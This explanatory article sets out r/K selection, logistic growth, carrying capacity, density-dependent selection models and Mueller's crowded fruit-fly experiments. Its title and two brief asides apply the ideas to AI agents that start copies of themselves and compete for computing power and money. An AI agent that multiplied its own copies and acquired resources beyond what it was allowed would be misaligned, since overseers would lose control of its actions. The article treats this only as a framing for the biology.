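# r/K selection, density dependence and carrying capacity applied to self-copying AI agents

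## What do r, K and r/K selection mean?

r/K selection is a scheme that ecologists proposed in the 1960s to explain why some organisms breed fast and die young while others grow slowly, breed late and live long. The letters come from an equation for population growth. In it, r (the intrinsic growth rate) is the growth rate per individual when a population is so small that crowding has no effect, and K (the carrying capacity) is the population size at which births and deaths balance. The American ecologists Robert MacArthur and Edward O. Wilson proposed in 1967 that uncrowded populations evolve towards quick multiplication, which they called r-selection, and crowded ones towards thrifty use of scarce resources, which they called K-selection. Eric Pianka, a postdoctoral associate of MacArthur's, extended the idea in 1970 to body size, age at first breeding and length of life. Biologists later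 gave the extended scheme up, mainly because it neglected the ages at which organisms die, but they kept the idea that crowding changes which traits natural selection favours.

The same reasoning is relevant to AI agents (AI systems that act on their own towards a goal) if they can start more copies of themselves. What would limit the number of copies, and would a shortage of computing power and money favour many cheap copies or a few capable ones?

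### Exponential growth

Take a population of N individuals in which each one produces b offspring per day on average and has a chance d of dying on that day. The population then grows by (b − d)N a day. Writing r for b − d, and dN/dt for the speed at which N changes over time, this becomes

dN/dt = rN

The growth rate per individual stays the same while the number of individuals rises, so the population grows by a larger amount each day. It doubles every 0.69/r days. With r at 0.5 per day, ten individuals become 74 after four days, about 550 after eight and about 220,000 after twenty.

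An organism's maximum r depends heavily on how soon it breeds. Ecologists write R0 for lifetime reproductive success, the number of offspring an individual is expected to leave, and T for the generation time. When R0 is close to 1, r is roughly the natural logarithm of R0 divided by T. *Population Growth and Regulation*, Pianka's course page at the University of Texas at Austin, gives this formula. If two organisms each leave 1.2 offspring, but one has a generation time of a month and the other a year, the first has twelve times the r. The highest r reached under ideal conditions varies between species by several orders of magnitude, and small, short-lived organisms such as the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* are near the top.

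### The logistic equation

No population keeps this up. The simplest way to build in a limit is the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

The bracket reduces each individual's contribution to growth as N rises. When N is tiny compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. When N is half of K, the bracket is 0.5 and each individual contributes half as much growth as it would in an empty habitat. At N = K the bracket is zero and growth stops. Above K it is negative and the population shrinks.

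Here is an illustration with invented numbers: ten individuals to start, r = 0.5 per day and K = 1,000.

| Day | Population | Growth per individual, per day | Individuals added per day | Population with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.495 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 69 | 0.465 | 32 | 74 |
| 8 | 355 | 0.322 | 115 | 546 |
| 12 | 803 | 0.099 | 79 | 4,034 |
| 16 | 968 | 0.016 | 16 | 29,810 |
| 20 | 996 | 0.002 | 2 | 220,265 |

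The limit has little effect for the first four days. The population as a whole grows fastest at 500, half of K, which it reaches early on the tenth day, but the growth rate per individual falls from the start. This matters for evolution because natural selection works through differences in growth per individual, not through how fast the whole population grows.

The Belgian mathematician Pierre Verhulst published the equation in 1838 with growth per individual written as r − αN, where α measures how much each additional individual reduces that growth. This is equivalent to the form with K, because the population stops growing when N = r/α, which is K. (In the illustration, α is 0.0005.) The evolutionary biologist Mallet argues in *The struggle for existence* that the choice of form has nonetheless misled generations of ecologists. The K form makes the limit look like a fixed property of the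 place, while the α form shows that the limit is where growth and crowding balance, so it can move when either changes.

According to Mallet, the K form became standard by accident. Raymond Pearl, an American biologist who independently rediscovered Verhulst's logistic equation in 1920, found K convenient for fitting curves to data. He believed he had found a physical law of population growth and predicted that the population of the United States would level off at 197 million; it is now well over 300 million. In 1953 an influential textbook by the ecologist Eugene Odum first linked K to "carrying capacity", a term range managers had used for the number of animals a piece of land could support.

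Few real populations follow the logistic model closely. It ignores sex, age and any delay between crowding and its effects, and Mallet notes that even approximate fits come mostly from single-celled organisms. It also leaves out Allee effects, in which very sparse populations shrink because their members cannot find mates or defend one another. It is useful as a first approximation, especially near the balance point.

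### Where K comes from

In ecology, density dependence means that birth or death rates change as a population becomes more crowded. For example, crowding can cause starvation, a shortage of nest sites and faster spread of infections. If a frost kills a third of the insects in a field whether there are a thousand or a million, those deaths are density-independent.

Colorado State University's *Lecture 6 Evidence for density dependence* (2017) gives a worked example of how the balance arises. Births per individual fall with crowding as 2 − 0.019N, and deaths per individual rise as 0.1 + 0.009N. At N = 20, births are 1.62 and deaths 0.28, so the population grows. At N = 90, births are 0.29 and deaths 0.91, so it shrinks. The lines cross at K, about 67.9, which is set by these two rates rather than by a fixed number of places in the habitat. The lines can also be curved, as in a second example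 from the same lecture, where they cross at about 93.5. If births and deaths at a given density vary from year to year, the crossing point becomes a range.

Suppose a harsh climate adds a constant 0.5 to the death rate at every density. The food supply and the effect of crowding have not changed, but the lines now cross at 50, so a density-independent cause of death has lowered the carrying capacity. This has surprised many ecologists, since one might expect extra deaths only to delay the population in reaching the same ceiling. Misunderstanding of this point also prolonged a dispute that ran from about 1950 to 1980. Herbert Andrewartha and Charles Birch held that climate largely sets the numbers of many animals, and their opponents took them to be denying that crowding mattered. Regular spraying keeps an insect pest scarce in the same way, because the poison kills regardless of crowding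 and the pest settles at a lower K.

The evidence supports the balance reading fairly well. Mallet reports an analysis of 128 studies in which toxic chemicals lowered the growth rate of aquatic species. K fell almost in proportion, with a slope of 0.94 (strict proportion would give 1). The relationship accounted for only about half of the variation, however. Rice-feeding leafhoppers reared at different temperatures gave a similar slope.

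Even when only space is limited, K can be lower than the number of spaces. Mallet describes a model with a fixed number of nest boxes, in which each newborn flies to a box at random and dies if the box is occupied. With illustrative figures of 100 boxes, 0.5 births per bird per year and a 0.1 yearly chance of death, the population settles at a K of 80. At that point only one newborn in five finds an empty box, so successful births are 0.1 per bird per year, which matches the death rate. If the birds lived longer or searched better, they would fill more of the 100 boxes.

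### What natural selection needs

A population can grow without evolving. Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that offspring at least partly inherit those differences, and that some variants leave more descendants because of them. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out these conditions in *The units of selection* (1970), and his formulation is still standard.

A short equation that Mallet derives for organisms that reproduce without sex makes the point exactly. Let p be the share of the population that belongs to type 1, and let R1 and R2 be the growth rates per individual of type 1 and of everyone else at the current level of crowding. Then

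dp/dt = (R1 − R2) p(1 − p)

The shares don't change if the types grow equally fast, because the first bracket is zero, or if everyone belongs to one type, because p is then 0 or 1. The equation includes inheritance by counting every offspring towards its parent's type. As an invented example, if the growth rates differ by 0.1 per generation, the faster-growing type goes from 1% to 99% of the population in about 92 generations.

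Natural selection therefore cannot act on a population of identical copies, however fast the population grows or however crowded it becomes. The population can fill its habitat, starve and crash without evolving. Selection starts when heritable differences appear, for instance through copying errors. Chance deaths among identical individuals are not selection, because the survivors pass on nothing that the dead lacked.

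### From the empty island to the full one

Mid-twentieth-century biologists generally read the early mathematical theory of natural selection as dealing with populations growing without limit. In such a population, the type with the highest r takes over. In *Some generalized theorems of natural selection* (1962), MacArthur asked what happens when the population has stopped growing. He concluded that "the carrying capacity of the environment, K, replaces fitness" as the quantity that selection acts on (quoted in Mallet).

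Suppose one type on its own would settle at 1,000 individuals and another at 1,200, and every individual crowds every other equally, whatever its type. If a few individuals of the second type arrive in a habitat holding 1,000 of the first, the total is still below 1,200, so they increase, or, in the usual term, invade. As the total rises above 1,000, the first type's growth rate falls below zero, and it dwindles while the second type grows to 1,200. The value of r affects how long this takes but not which type wins. This result depends on the assumption of equal crowding, and Mallet shows that other outcomes follow without it.

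MacArthur and Wilson applied the argument to island colonization in *The Theory of Island Biogeography* (1967). The first colonists of an island find plenty of food and few competitors. Their descendants multiply until the island is full and food becomes short. Selection therefore acts on the same genes under different conditions early and late in colonization. Mainland populations can go through the same cycle repeatedly, because a storm or a hard winter kills many of them and leaves abundant resources for the survivors. MacArthur and Wilson linked r-selection with the strongly seasonal temperate regions and K-selection with the more constant tropics, building on Dobzhansky's *Evolution in the Tropics* (1950).

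They made their predictions about the organisms themselves in one paragraph. Without crowding, the types that harvest the most food will raise the largest families, "even if wastefully". In a crowded place, the types that can still replace themselves at the lowest level of food will win, and "there must be no waste".

An invented example shows why crowding changes which type wins. On the empty island, where food is plentiful, a greedy type gathers 12 units of food and needs 3 to produce each offspring, so it leaves four. A thrifty type gathers only 4 units but needs 2 per offspring, so it leaves two. The ratio of greedy to thrifty therefore doubles every generation. Crowding then cuts everyone's harvest to 2 units. Each type still needs the same amount of food per offspring, so the thrifty type leaves one and holds its numbers, while the greedy type leaves two thirds of an offspring on average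 and declines.

MacArthur and Wilson also relied on a trade-off, meaning that improving one trait worsens another. If one type could both take in the most food when it is plentiful and use food most efficiently when it is scarce, it would win in both conditions and there would be nothing for the scheme to explain. Experiments have given mixed results on whether living things face this trade-off.

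### Pianka's table

Pianka (1970) turned this short argument into a general account of life histories. A life history is an individual's schedule of growth, reproduction and death. His table, reproduced in *r- and K-selection revisited* (Reznick, Bryant and Bashey, 2002), compared r-selection and K-selection feature by feature.

| Feature | r-selection | K-selection | Already in MacArthur and Wilson's argument? |
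|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | variable or unpredictable | fairly constant or predictable | yes |
| Deaths | often catastrophic, regardless of crowding | dependent on crowding | yes |
| Survival by age | often heavy losses among the young | steady losses, or most reach old age | no |
| Population size | variable, away from balance | fairly constant, near balance | yes |
| Competition | often slack | usually keen | yes |
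| Relative abundance of species | often departs from the "broken stick" pattern | usually fits it | no |
| Growth and resources | high maximum r | low resource thresholds, greater competitive ability | yes |
| Development | rapid | slow | no |
| First reproduction | early | delayed | no |
| Body size | small | larger | no |
| Breeding | once in a lifetime | repeatedly | no |
| Length of life | short | long | no |
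| Leads to | productivity | efficiency | yes |

(The broken stick is a model of how individuals divide among the species of a community, as if someone had snapped a stick at random points. Competitive ability is how well a type holds or takes resources when others want them, as distinct from how fast it multiplies when resources are free.)

The rows from MacArthur and Wilson describe the surroundings and how an organism uses food. The rows Pianka added are mostly about the organism's body and the timing of its life, and they are the ones people now remember, through contrasts such as mice and elephants or dandelions and oaks. Pianka's rows cannot be derived from the logistic equation, which treats all individuals as the same size and able to breed from birth, so it cannot show crowding delaying maturity or increasing body size. Reznick and colleagues judge that Pianka's predictions make sense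 in terms of population dynamics, but that the K-selected traits are hard to justify on their own and are in the table chiefly as opposites of the r-selected ones. Some of these traits have a plausible explanation. For example, where food is short, a parent may do better to produce a few large young that can compete than many small ones that will starve. But that explanation relies on a separate claim about how offspring size affects survival, which needs its own evidence.

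Pianka described a continuum on which no organism is wholly r-selected or K-selected. According to Kim Cuddington's summary for the research organisation Rethink Priorities (*Life history classification*), he placed most land vertebrates towards the K end and most land insects towards the r end, with exceptions such as the cicadas that take 17 years to mature. He noted that fish span the whole continuum.

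The scheme spread quickly, and Reznick and colleagues offer several reasons. It built on the fact that a trait that serves an organism well at low density may serve it badly at high density. The table was easy to grasp; Pianka had first made it for an elementary class in population biology at the University of Texas. The scheme also appealed to biologists who wanted general laws, a goal MacArthur had championed, in a subject full of particular cases. A biologist who knew roughly how often a lizard bred could place it on the scale and predict many of its other traits.

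The idea of r/K selection also prompted research. A comparative survey of lizard life histories in 1970 covered 88 species, with full data for only 37. By 1988 its successor covered 149, with full data for 122. Citations of Pianka's paper peaked in the early 1980s, by which time a growing share of them were critical.

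## When does crowding favour competitive ability over fast growth?

MacArthur's argument compares an empty habitat with a full one, but most populations spend much of their time in between. A fuller theory needs each type's growth rate at every level of crowding. Roughgarden (1971), in *Density‐Dependent Natural Selection*, took the simplest case, where each type's fitness falls linearly as the total population rises. Two such lines can cross, in which case one type does better below that population size and the other above it.

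### Growth lines that cross

Take two types of an organism that reproduces without sex, with invented numbers. If N is the total population, counting both types, the growth rates per individual per day are:

type A: 1 − N/800

type B: 0.5 − N/2,000

A grows twice as fast as B in an empty habitat, since A's r is 1 and B's is 0.5. When each lives alone, A levels off at a K of 800 and B at 1,000.

| Total population | A's growth per individual, per day | B's growth per individual, per day | Type that gains share |
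|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | A |
| 400 | 0.50 | 0.30 | A |
| 667 | 0.17 | 0.17 | neither |
| 800 | 0 | 0.10 | B |
| 1,000 | −0.25 | 0 | B |

Suppose A arrives first and fills the habitat to 800. A few newcomers of type B still grow at 0.1 per day, because crowding affects them less. As they multiply, the total rises above 800 and A starts to shrink, until only B remains, at 1,000. The opposite invasion fails, because a few As among 1,000 Bs decline at 0.25 per day.

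In Roughgarden's terms, A is the high-r type, which contributes most to growth without crowding, and B is the high-K type, whose contribution suffers least from crowding. Each additional individual in the habitat lowers A's growth rate by 0.00125 and B's by only 0.0005. The two growth rates cross at 667 individuals, which is the difference between the r values (0.5) divided by the difference between these sensitivities (0.00075).

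Crowding reverses the ranking only if the faster breeder is so much more sensitive to crowding that the lines cross while both types are still growing. Many pairs of types do not meet this condition. If the type with the higher r is also less sensitive, its line is higher at every density and it always wins. Even if it is more sensitive, the lines may cross only at a density that neither type can sustain. For example, if B's growth rate were 0.5 − N/1,000, the lines would cross at 2,000, and A would win in both an empty habitat and a full one despite being more sensitive.

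### Losses, storms and empty land

If a predator or pesticide kills both types at the same rate m at every density, both lines drop by m and still cross at 667. The population size at which growth stops falls further for B, because B's line is flatter. A now levels off at 800 − 800m and B at 1,000 − 2,000m. At m = 0.1, B still has the higher K, 800 against 720. At m = 0.3, A has the higher K, 560 against 400.

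The two are equal when m is 1/6, the growth rate of both types at the crossing point. When m is higher, the losses keep the total below 667 and A wins, even though crowding still limits the population. So to predict which type wins, one has to know whether the population's carrying capacity is above or below the crossing point, not just that the population has reached it.

The same reasoning applies to populations that rise and fall. The ratio of As to Bs grows at the difference between their growth rates, 0.5 − 0.00075N, so its change over a given period depends only on the average of N over that period. A gains on B if the average is below 667. A storm that kills the same fraction of each type doesn't itself change the ratio, and affects the outcome only by lowering N for a while.

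If a storm kills nine tenths of the population at regular intervals, the average effect is the same as a constant loss of 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) divided by the interval in days. This loss exceeds 1/6 per day if storms come more often than about every 14 days. A therefore wins with weekly storms and B wins with monthly ones, even though A does better for roughly the first six days after each monthly storm, while the habitat refills. Roughgarden similarly found that mild environments favour high K at the expense of r, and harshly seasonal ones favour high r at the expense of K.

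Between these extremes, Roughgarden showed that a moderately harsh seasonal environment can keep both high-r and high-K genes in a sexually reproducing population indefinitely. A and B don't coexist in the example because they reproduce asexually and their growth rates both fall linearly with the same total population, so one always has the higher average growth rate.

Random variation between good and bad years acts like an extra loss. A population that grows by half one year and shrinks by half the next is down by a quarter after two years, although its average yearly growth is zero. If the variation affects both types alike, it helps the one with the higher r. Mallet cites Lande, Engen and Sæther (2009) for the point that r affects the outcome of competition when the environment fluctuates. In a constant environment with equal crowding, only K would count. Wild fruit fly populations have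 large booms and busts every year, and Bertram and Masel (2017) point out in *Density-dependent selection and the limits of relative fitness* that strong selection on the flies' genes changes direction with the seasons.

Fast growth does best when a population expands into empty land. If five As and five Bs land in the invented habitat when it is empty, A makes up about 90% of the population by the seventh day, when the total passes 667. Its share then falls slowly, because B's advantage is only about 0.1 per day at first. In the second week, A would still dominate a habitat that looked full. B does not outnumber A until about day 26.

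A can stay ahead of B as long as there is more empty land to spread into. In the standard model of spread by random dispersal, a front advances at a speed proportional to the square root of the growth rate just ahead of it. A grows at 1 per day in empty land, while B grows at 0.1 per day in land that A has already filled, so B's front moves at a little under a third of A's speed. The belt that A occupies widens until the empty land runs out, and then B takes over the whole belt.

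### Types that interfere with each other

So far, every individual has added the same amount of crowding, whatever its type. This is a strong assumption, because animals fight over territory, bacteria poison one another, and a plant may shade a neighbour more than it shades itself. Ecologists call such direct harm interference, as distinct from exploitation, in which rivals affect each other only by using up what both need. With interference, a type's growth depends on the mix of types as well as the total population, so a single line plotted against the total no longer describes it.

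The standard tool is the Lotka-Volterra competition model, which adds a rival's effect to the logistic equation. Bring in a third type, C, with a K of only 600. Let x be the effect of one B on the growth of C, relative to the effect of one C, and let y be the effect of one C on the growth of B, relative to the effect of one B. Write n for the number of each type. The growth rates per individual are then

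type C: r(1 − (n of C + x × n of B)/600)

type B: r(1 − (n of B + y × n of C)/1,000)

where each type has its own r. Equal crowding means that x and y are both 1, and B then wins because of its higher K.

If x is 0.5, however, it takes 1,200 Bs to stop C from growing, and the habitat supports only 1,000, so C can invade. In general, C can invade if x is below 0.6, the ratio of C's K to B's. Once C has taken over, B can return only if it can grow among 600 Cs. If y is 2, 500 Cs are enough to stop B from growing, so it can't return. It could return if y were below 1.67. The growth rates r don't affect either condition, but they do affect how long the takeover lasts.

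| Effect of one B on C (x) | Effect of one C on B (y) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2 | B wins and the population is 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 | C wins and the population is 600 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | both persist, with 700 Bs and 250 Cs |
| 0.8 | 2 | whichever type is established keeps the other out |

In the second row, natural selection has cut the population by 40%, with no change in the habitat. In a starker case from Mallet, one type settles at 50 individuals and has an r of 0.03, while the other settles at 100 and has an r of 0.05. The second type has little effect on the first (the equivalent of x is 0.44), but the first suppresses the second more than twice as strongly as the second suppresses itself. The first type takes over completely despite its lower r and K, and the population halves.

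The last row departs from the simple theory in a different way. With equal crowding, the order of arrival affects only how long the better type takes to win, but here it decides the winner. Fast growth can then have a lasting effect in a crowded place, because the faster type is more likely to establish itself first.

*Another Way to Calculate Fitness from Life History Variables* points to the possibility that one type defeats a second, which defeats a third, which defeats the first. No single number, including r or K, could then express how fit each type is.

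MacArthur's reasoning allowed for interference. Mallet reads the 1962 paper as assuming equal crowding, but Bertram and Masel note that the general form of the argument has four values called K. Two are the population sizes at which each type stops growing when alone. The other two are the numbers of a rival that would stop each type from growing, such as the 1,200 Bs above. Selection in a crowded place can favour the ability to keep growing at higher densities, or the ability to stop rivals from growing at lower ones. Some biologists call selection for suppressing rivals α-selection. In the Lotka-Volterra model, the total population dips partway through a takeover by suppression, even if the two types have the same K, because the winner suppresses the loser more than the loser suppresses itself.

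### Competing for food

The Lotka-Volterra effects summarise competition without giving its cause. Another approach, which the ecologist David Tilman developed from about 1980, starts from the resource that organisms use up. Each type has a resource level, written R\*, at which its births balance its deaths. A population on its own grows until it has reduced the resource to its R\*. According to Tilman's rule, the type with the lowest R\* excludes the others, because it reduces the resource below the level they need to replace themselves.

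In an invented example, two microbes live on the same food, and their births level off as food becomes plentiful. At food level R, the fast type has R/(4 + R) births per individual per day, and the hardy type has 0.5R/(1 + R). If both die at 0.1 per day, births equal deaths at a food level of 0.44 for the fast type and 0.25 for the hardy type. The hardy type therefore eats the food down to 0.25, where the fast type has only 0.06 births per individual per day, below its death rate of 0.1, so it dies out.

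Now raise deaths to 0.4 per day for both. The fast type breaks even at 2.67 and the hardy type at 4, so the fast type wins. The switch comes when the death rate is 1/3, which is the growth rate, before deaths, at the food level where the two birth curves cross. This is the same effect as in the example with A and B: heavy losses leave more food uneaten and so favour the type that does best when food is plentiful. (If AI agents had to buy their computing power, its price would play a similar part to the food level, and the type that could pay the highest price and still cover its costs would be the last one left.)

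Under Tilman's rule, the type that leaves the least food wins, even if the food supports fewer of its individuals. Suppose 100 units of food arrive each day, the organisms eat it as fast as it arrives, and a tenth of them die each day. A type that uses one unit of food per offspring can then maintain 1,000 individuals, and a type that uses two units can maintain 500. If the second type finds scarce food well enough to have the lower R\*, it will win and the population will halve.

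The rule also requires that rivals affect each other only through the food, and that the food is well mixed, so that what one individual leaves is available to all. Bertram and Masel argue that it fits plants less well, because nutrients move slowly through soil and plants compete with their neighbours. The first seedling to reach a patch may keep it whatever its R\*, in which case competition for food looks more like competition for territory.

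### The lottery for vacant sites

*The nest site lottery* (Argasinski and Broom, 2013) analyses selection in the nest-box model, where newborns survive only if they find an empty box. Once the population reaches its stable size, newborns compete for the boxes left by dead adults. Every newborn has the same chance of getting one, whatever its type, so selection favours the type that produces the most newborns per adult death. Adults in the model do not age, so this ratio equals R0.

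The bird in the earlier nest-box example is long-lived. With 0.5 births a year and a yearly death rate of 0.1, it produces five newborns per adult death. An invented short-lived rival, with 1.2 births a year and a death rate of 0.4, produces only three. The rival's r is 0.8 against the long-lived bird's 0.4, so it spreads twice as fast in an empty wood. At the long-lived bird's K of 80, only one newborn in five succeeds, and the short-lived type shrinks because each adult adds 0.24 birds a year against a death rate of 0.4. The long-lived type has the higher growth rate once more than 57 boxes are full.

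Crowding here favours long life, even without fighting or differences in feeding. Adults keep their boxes, so crowding harms only newborns. When vacancies are rare, an adult gains more by surviving than by producing another newborn that will probably fail. This is one mechanism that supports part of Pianka's K column, and it depends on crowding killing the young but not adults.

If two types produce the same number of newborns per death, Argasinski and Broom find that selection favours the one with the faster turnover, meaning higher births and higher deaths. Suppose another bird has one birth a year and a death rate of 0.2, which is also five newborns per death. While the short-lived type is still present and the average is, say, four, this bird increases at 0.05 a year and the original long-lived bird at 0.025. The advantage disappears once everyone left produces five newborns per death.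 So the theory has a two-stage criterion: the highest R0 comes first, and the highest r matters only among types that tie. (The derivation requires that the population stays close to its stable size while the shares of the types change.)

Bertram and Masel added competitive ability to a lottery of this kind. Each adult needs a territory. Juveniles scatter at random, and those that land on an occupied territory die. If several land on the same vacant territory, each one's chance of winning it is proportional to its competitive ability, c. For example, a juvenile with a c of 3 that meets two juveniles with a c of 1 wins three times in five.

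The benefit of greater competitive ability (c) depends on how often juveniles meet. If an average of 0.1 juveniles arrive per vacant territory, about 90% of them land alone and take the territory without a contest. At an average of one, 37% land alone, and at five, fewer than 1% do. But when adults hold almost all the territories, each type can win only a few vacancies relative to its population. In Bertram and Masel's model, selection on c is therefore strongest at an intermediate density. The advantage of a higher birth rate declines steadily as the habitat fills, while the advantage of a lower death rate is the same at every density.

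In this model, raising competitive ability doesn't change the population size. Births determine how many vacancies receive at least one juvenile, deaths determine how many vacancies there are, and c determines only which competitor wins. A type with five times the competitive ability of its rival can replace it while the number of adults stays at equilibrium. This differs from MacArthur's result, where the winner in a crowded habitat raises the total, and from the case of C, where it lowers the total. Bertram and Masel attribute the difference to the surplus of juveniles, because most of those that lose would have died anyway.

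They are careful about how far this applies because they don't know which kind of crowding is more common in nature. A trait that wins contests may also affect births or deaths, which would change the population size.

### Thrift is not competitive ability

MacArthur and Wilson treat efficient use of resources and success in a crowd as one quality. Masel (2014) separates them in *Eco-evolutionary "fitness" in 3 dimensions*, whose dimensions are r (growth rate when there is room), K (parsimony, or how little territory an individual takes up) and c (relative ability to win contests).

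Her argument about parsimony is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a habitat holds 1,000 individuals of a type that each need one plot of land. One mutant needs only 0.8 of a plot, so that a population of such mutants would reach 1,250. In MacArthur's formula, where growth is r(1 − N/K) with each type's own K, the mutant immediately grows at 0.2r and everyone else at zero. But the mutant has freed just a fifth of a plot, and any individual can use it. If the habitat has no spatial structure, Masel argues, the formula should add up the land that everyone occupies:

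growth of each type = r(1 − (n of type 1/K of type 1 + n of type 2/K of type 2 + …))

With 999 ordinary individuals and one parsimonious mutant, 0.9998 of the land is in use, so both types grow at 0.0002r and their shares don't change. The mutant has no advantage, and it has a disadvantage only if parsimony lowers its r or c.

Thrift can spread by natural selection if it mainly benefits the thrifty individual's relatives. This generally requires that groups differ and that the better groups leave more descendants, which biologists call group selection. Masel describes arranging this for microbes by putting one cell in each of many tiny droplets of food, letting its descendants fill the droplet, then mixing everything and starting again. A thrifty cell's descendants have their droplet to themselves, so they benefit from whatever they leave and contribute more cells to the next round.

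This is consistent with the success of the thrifty type on the crowded island, which needed less food per offspring. It turned the food it had already eaten into more offspring, so it kept the benefit of its thrift. In Masel's analysis of food rather than territory, such an improvement raises r and K by the same factor. If an organism instead leaves food or land for others, they get the benefit. MacArthur and Wilson's "no waste" is sound as a prediction about converting food into offspring, but not about restraint.

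Masel shows that using MacArthur's K is equivalent to assuming that parsimony and competitive ability always rise together. That would explain why MacArthur's form of K-selection is so powerful in models, but there is no reason why a type that is better at winning territory should also need less of it. The formula could also describe a mutant that uses a resource its rivals neglect. Masel considers such mutants rare and gives one exception, the *E. coli* in Richard Lenski's long-running laboratory populations that became able to feed on citrate.

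Her own equation adds c. Let D be the proportion of the territory that the present population needs, b the birth rate without crowding and μ the death rate from causes unrelated to crowding. Then

growth of a type = b(1 − D + (c/average c)D)(1 − D) − μ

The last bracket is the share of territory still free, and the first is the effect of contests. For a type with twice the average competitive ability, the first bracket equals 1 + D, so the type has a 10% advantage in births when a tenth of the territory is in use and a 90% advantage when nine tenths is. The first bracket always averages 1 across the population, so if types differ only in c, one can replace another without changing the total, as in the lottery.

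In a crowded habitat, success depends on the product of b and c. A type needs many offspring to reach the vacancies and good odds of winning them, so fast reproduction still helps. Masel links this to a scheme that the plant ecologist Philip Grime proposed in the 1970s, which has three strategies instead of two: colonising open ground, tolerating hardship and competing. In her terms, open ground selects for r, hardship for r and K together, and competition for r and c together.

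Masel's scheme makes sense of some observations that puzzled people working with only r and K. Killifish from populations adapted to low density had a higher r and a lower competitive ability (c) than those adapted to high density, but the same carrying capacity. The equal carrying capacities would be odd if crowding always selected for a higher K, but not if it selects for c. This is one case, and Masel presents the three dimensions as a working hypothesis about which distinctions matter most within a single population. Between species, differences in which resources they use may matter more.

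Because of this separation, if greater competitive ability comes with fewer births or lower survival, each change that helps an individual beat its neighbours can also leave the population smaller. In some models this continues until the population dies out, which biologists call evolutionary suicide.

### Is K a trait at all?

Mallet objects that biologists who speak of selection for K often treat K as an inherited trait. K equals r/α, so a higher K may reflect only a higher r. If two types have the same α of 0.001 but one has an r of 0.055 and the other 0.05, their carrying capacities are 55 and 50. The type with the higher K takes over, and a biologist who watched the crowded population might report K-selection. But that type's growth rate is 0.005 higher at every density, so it would have taken over just as quickly in an empty habitat.

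Mallet ran into the problem in his fieldwork on two closely related butterflies in Ecuador, *Heliconius himera* and *Heliconius erato*. One lives in dry upland forest and the other in humid rainforest, and they replace each other across a zone about 5 km wide. They are almost the same size and lay their eggs on the same plants, which limit their numbers. He first supposed that each had a higher r in its own type of forest. In the usual form of the competition model, however, r does not affect which species wins, and the carrying capacities of these two should be about equal, so neither ought to exclude the other. When the equations are written in terms of r and α, a higher r raises both the density a species can reach and the pressure it puts on its rival, which can explain why each species excludes the other from its own forest.

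A fixed K can give absurd results. Suppose deaths exceed births, so that r is negative, and the population is larger than K. Both factors in r(1 − N/K) are then negative, so their product is positive and the population grows faster and faster. In 1925 the statistician Edwin Bidwell Wilson used this to mock Pearl's law of population growth, showing that when fitted to Canadian figures it gave Canada an infinite population by 2012. If the growth rate is written as r − αN instead, the same population shrinks.

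Masel accepts much of this but doubts that replacing K with α throughout is practical. Each type would need its own r and a separate α for its response to each type present, including itself. Ten types would need 110 parameters, compared with 40 in her scheme. Any usable model has to leave out most of these parameters, and she would rather choose openly which differences to keep.

Defenders of r/K selection make a narrower claim, that different traits bring success at high and at low density. Reznick and colleagues find the arguments of Mark Boyce (1984) and Laurence Mueller (1997) for this original theory convincing. Mueller compared r- and K-selection to the frictionless pucks of physics, which are useful because they leave things out. This defence requires only that growth lines cross at densities real populations reach. It doesn't depend on K being a trait, or on any of Pianka's predictions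 about body size and lifespan.

Mallet's criticism allows for such crossings, but he suspects they are not typical. He suggests that variants within one species will tend to differ more in their basic birth and death rates than in their sensitivity to crowding. If so, the variant that wins in an empty habitat will usually win in a full one too, and most natural selection within species will depend little on density. He offers this as a plausible expectation and has not measured it. Testing it requires keeping some populations crowded and others uncrowded for many generations, then comparing their descendants at both densities.

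## What happened when biologists bred populations under crowding?

In the early 1970s, biologists compared wild populations that they believed had lived at different densities. These comparisons proved little, because the populations could differ in many ways besides crowding and their past densities were often uncertain. In 1978, the evolutionary biologist Laurence Mueller therefore began a laboratory experiment on the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. He took populations from a single source and kept some sparse and others crowded, with other conditions as similar as possible. His 1991 paper, *Ecological determinants of life-history evolution*, reviews the results from roughly the first 200 generations.

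### Flies kept sparse and flies kept crowded

Three sparse populations each bred from 50 adults per generation, and their larvae had plenty of room and food. The crowded populations held about 1,000 adults, and both larvae and adults were severely crowded.

After eight generations, Mueller and the geneticist Francisco Ayala measured how fast each population grew from 10, 750 and 1,000 adults. Flies whose ancestors were kept at low density grew faster from 10 adults, while flies whose ancestors were crowded grew faster from 750 and 1,000. The growth lines therefore crossed somewhere between 10 and 750 adults, as Roughgarden's theory requires.

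However, Mueller and Ayala compared the two sets of flies with each other and not with their common ancestor, so they could not tell whether the crowded flies had improved at high density or the sparse flies had got worse. Populations of 50 can also deteriorate by chance, because harmful mutations spread more easily in small populations, so the differences might have had nothing to do with density.

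Mueller ran two tests of whether harmful mutations explained the difference between the sparse and crowded flies. In the first, he crossed the sparse populations with one another. If each had accumulated its own harmful mutations, the hybrids should have recovered towards the values of the crowded flies, because a healthy gene from one parent would mask a damaged one from the other. Instead, the hybrids' feeding rate, competitive ability and choice of where to pupate (enter the stage before adulthood) fell between those of their parents.

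Then, after about 200 generations, he moved flies from sparse populations into crowded cultures. Within 25 generations, their populations grew faster at high density and more slowly at low density than those of flies that had stayed sparse. Their larvae also fed faster. This is the best evidence from the flies that living in the crowded cultures caused the change, because the same stock evolved in the expected direction once its conditions changed.

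The trade-off still depends on which flies are compared. Mueller and Ayala also measured 25 populations whose flies carried two identical copies of a second chromosome from the wild, a different one in each population. Across these populations, they found no trade-off between growth at low density and growth at high density.

### What made crowded larvae successful

The populations differed mainly in their larvae. After about 30 generations, adults from sparse and crowded populations survived and laid eggs equally well at low density. But when larvae were crowded, those with crowded ancestors survived better, partly because fewer of them pupated on the surface of the food, where many pupae die. They also grew into larger adults, and larger females lay more eggs.

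To test competitive ability, Mueller raised larvae on measured amounts of food alongside a standard strain that carried a genetic marker. Larvae from crowded populations had an average competitive ability of 1.14, compared with 0.72 for those from sparse populations. Mueller and Amitabh Joshi also counted the movements of the larvae's mouthparts and found that those from crowded populations ate faster.

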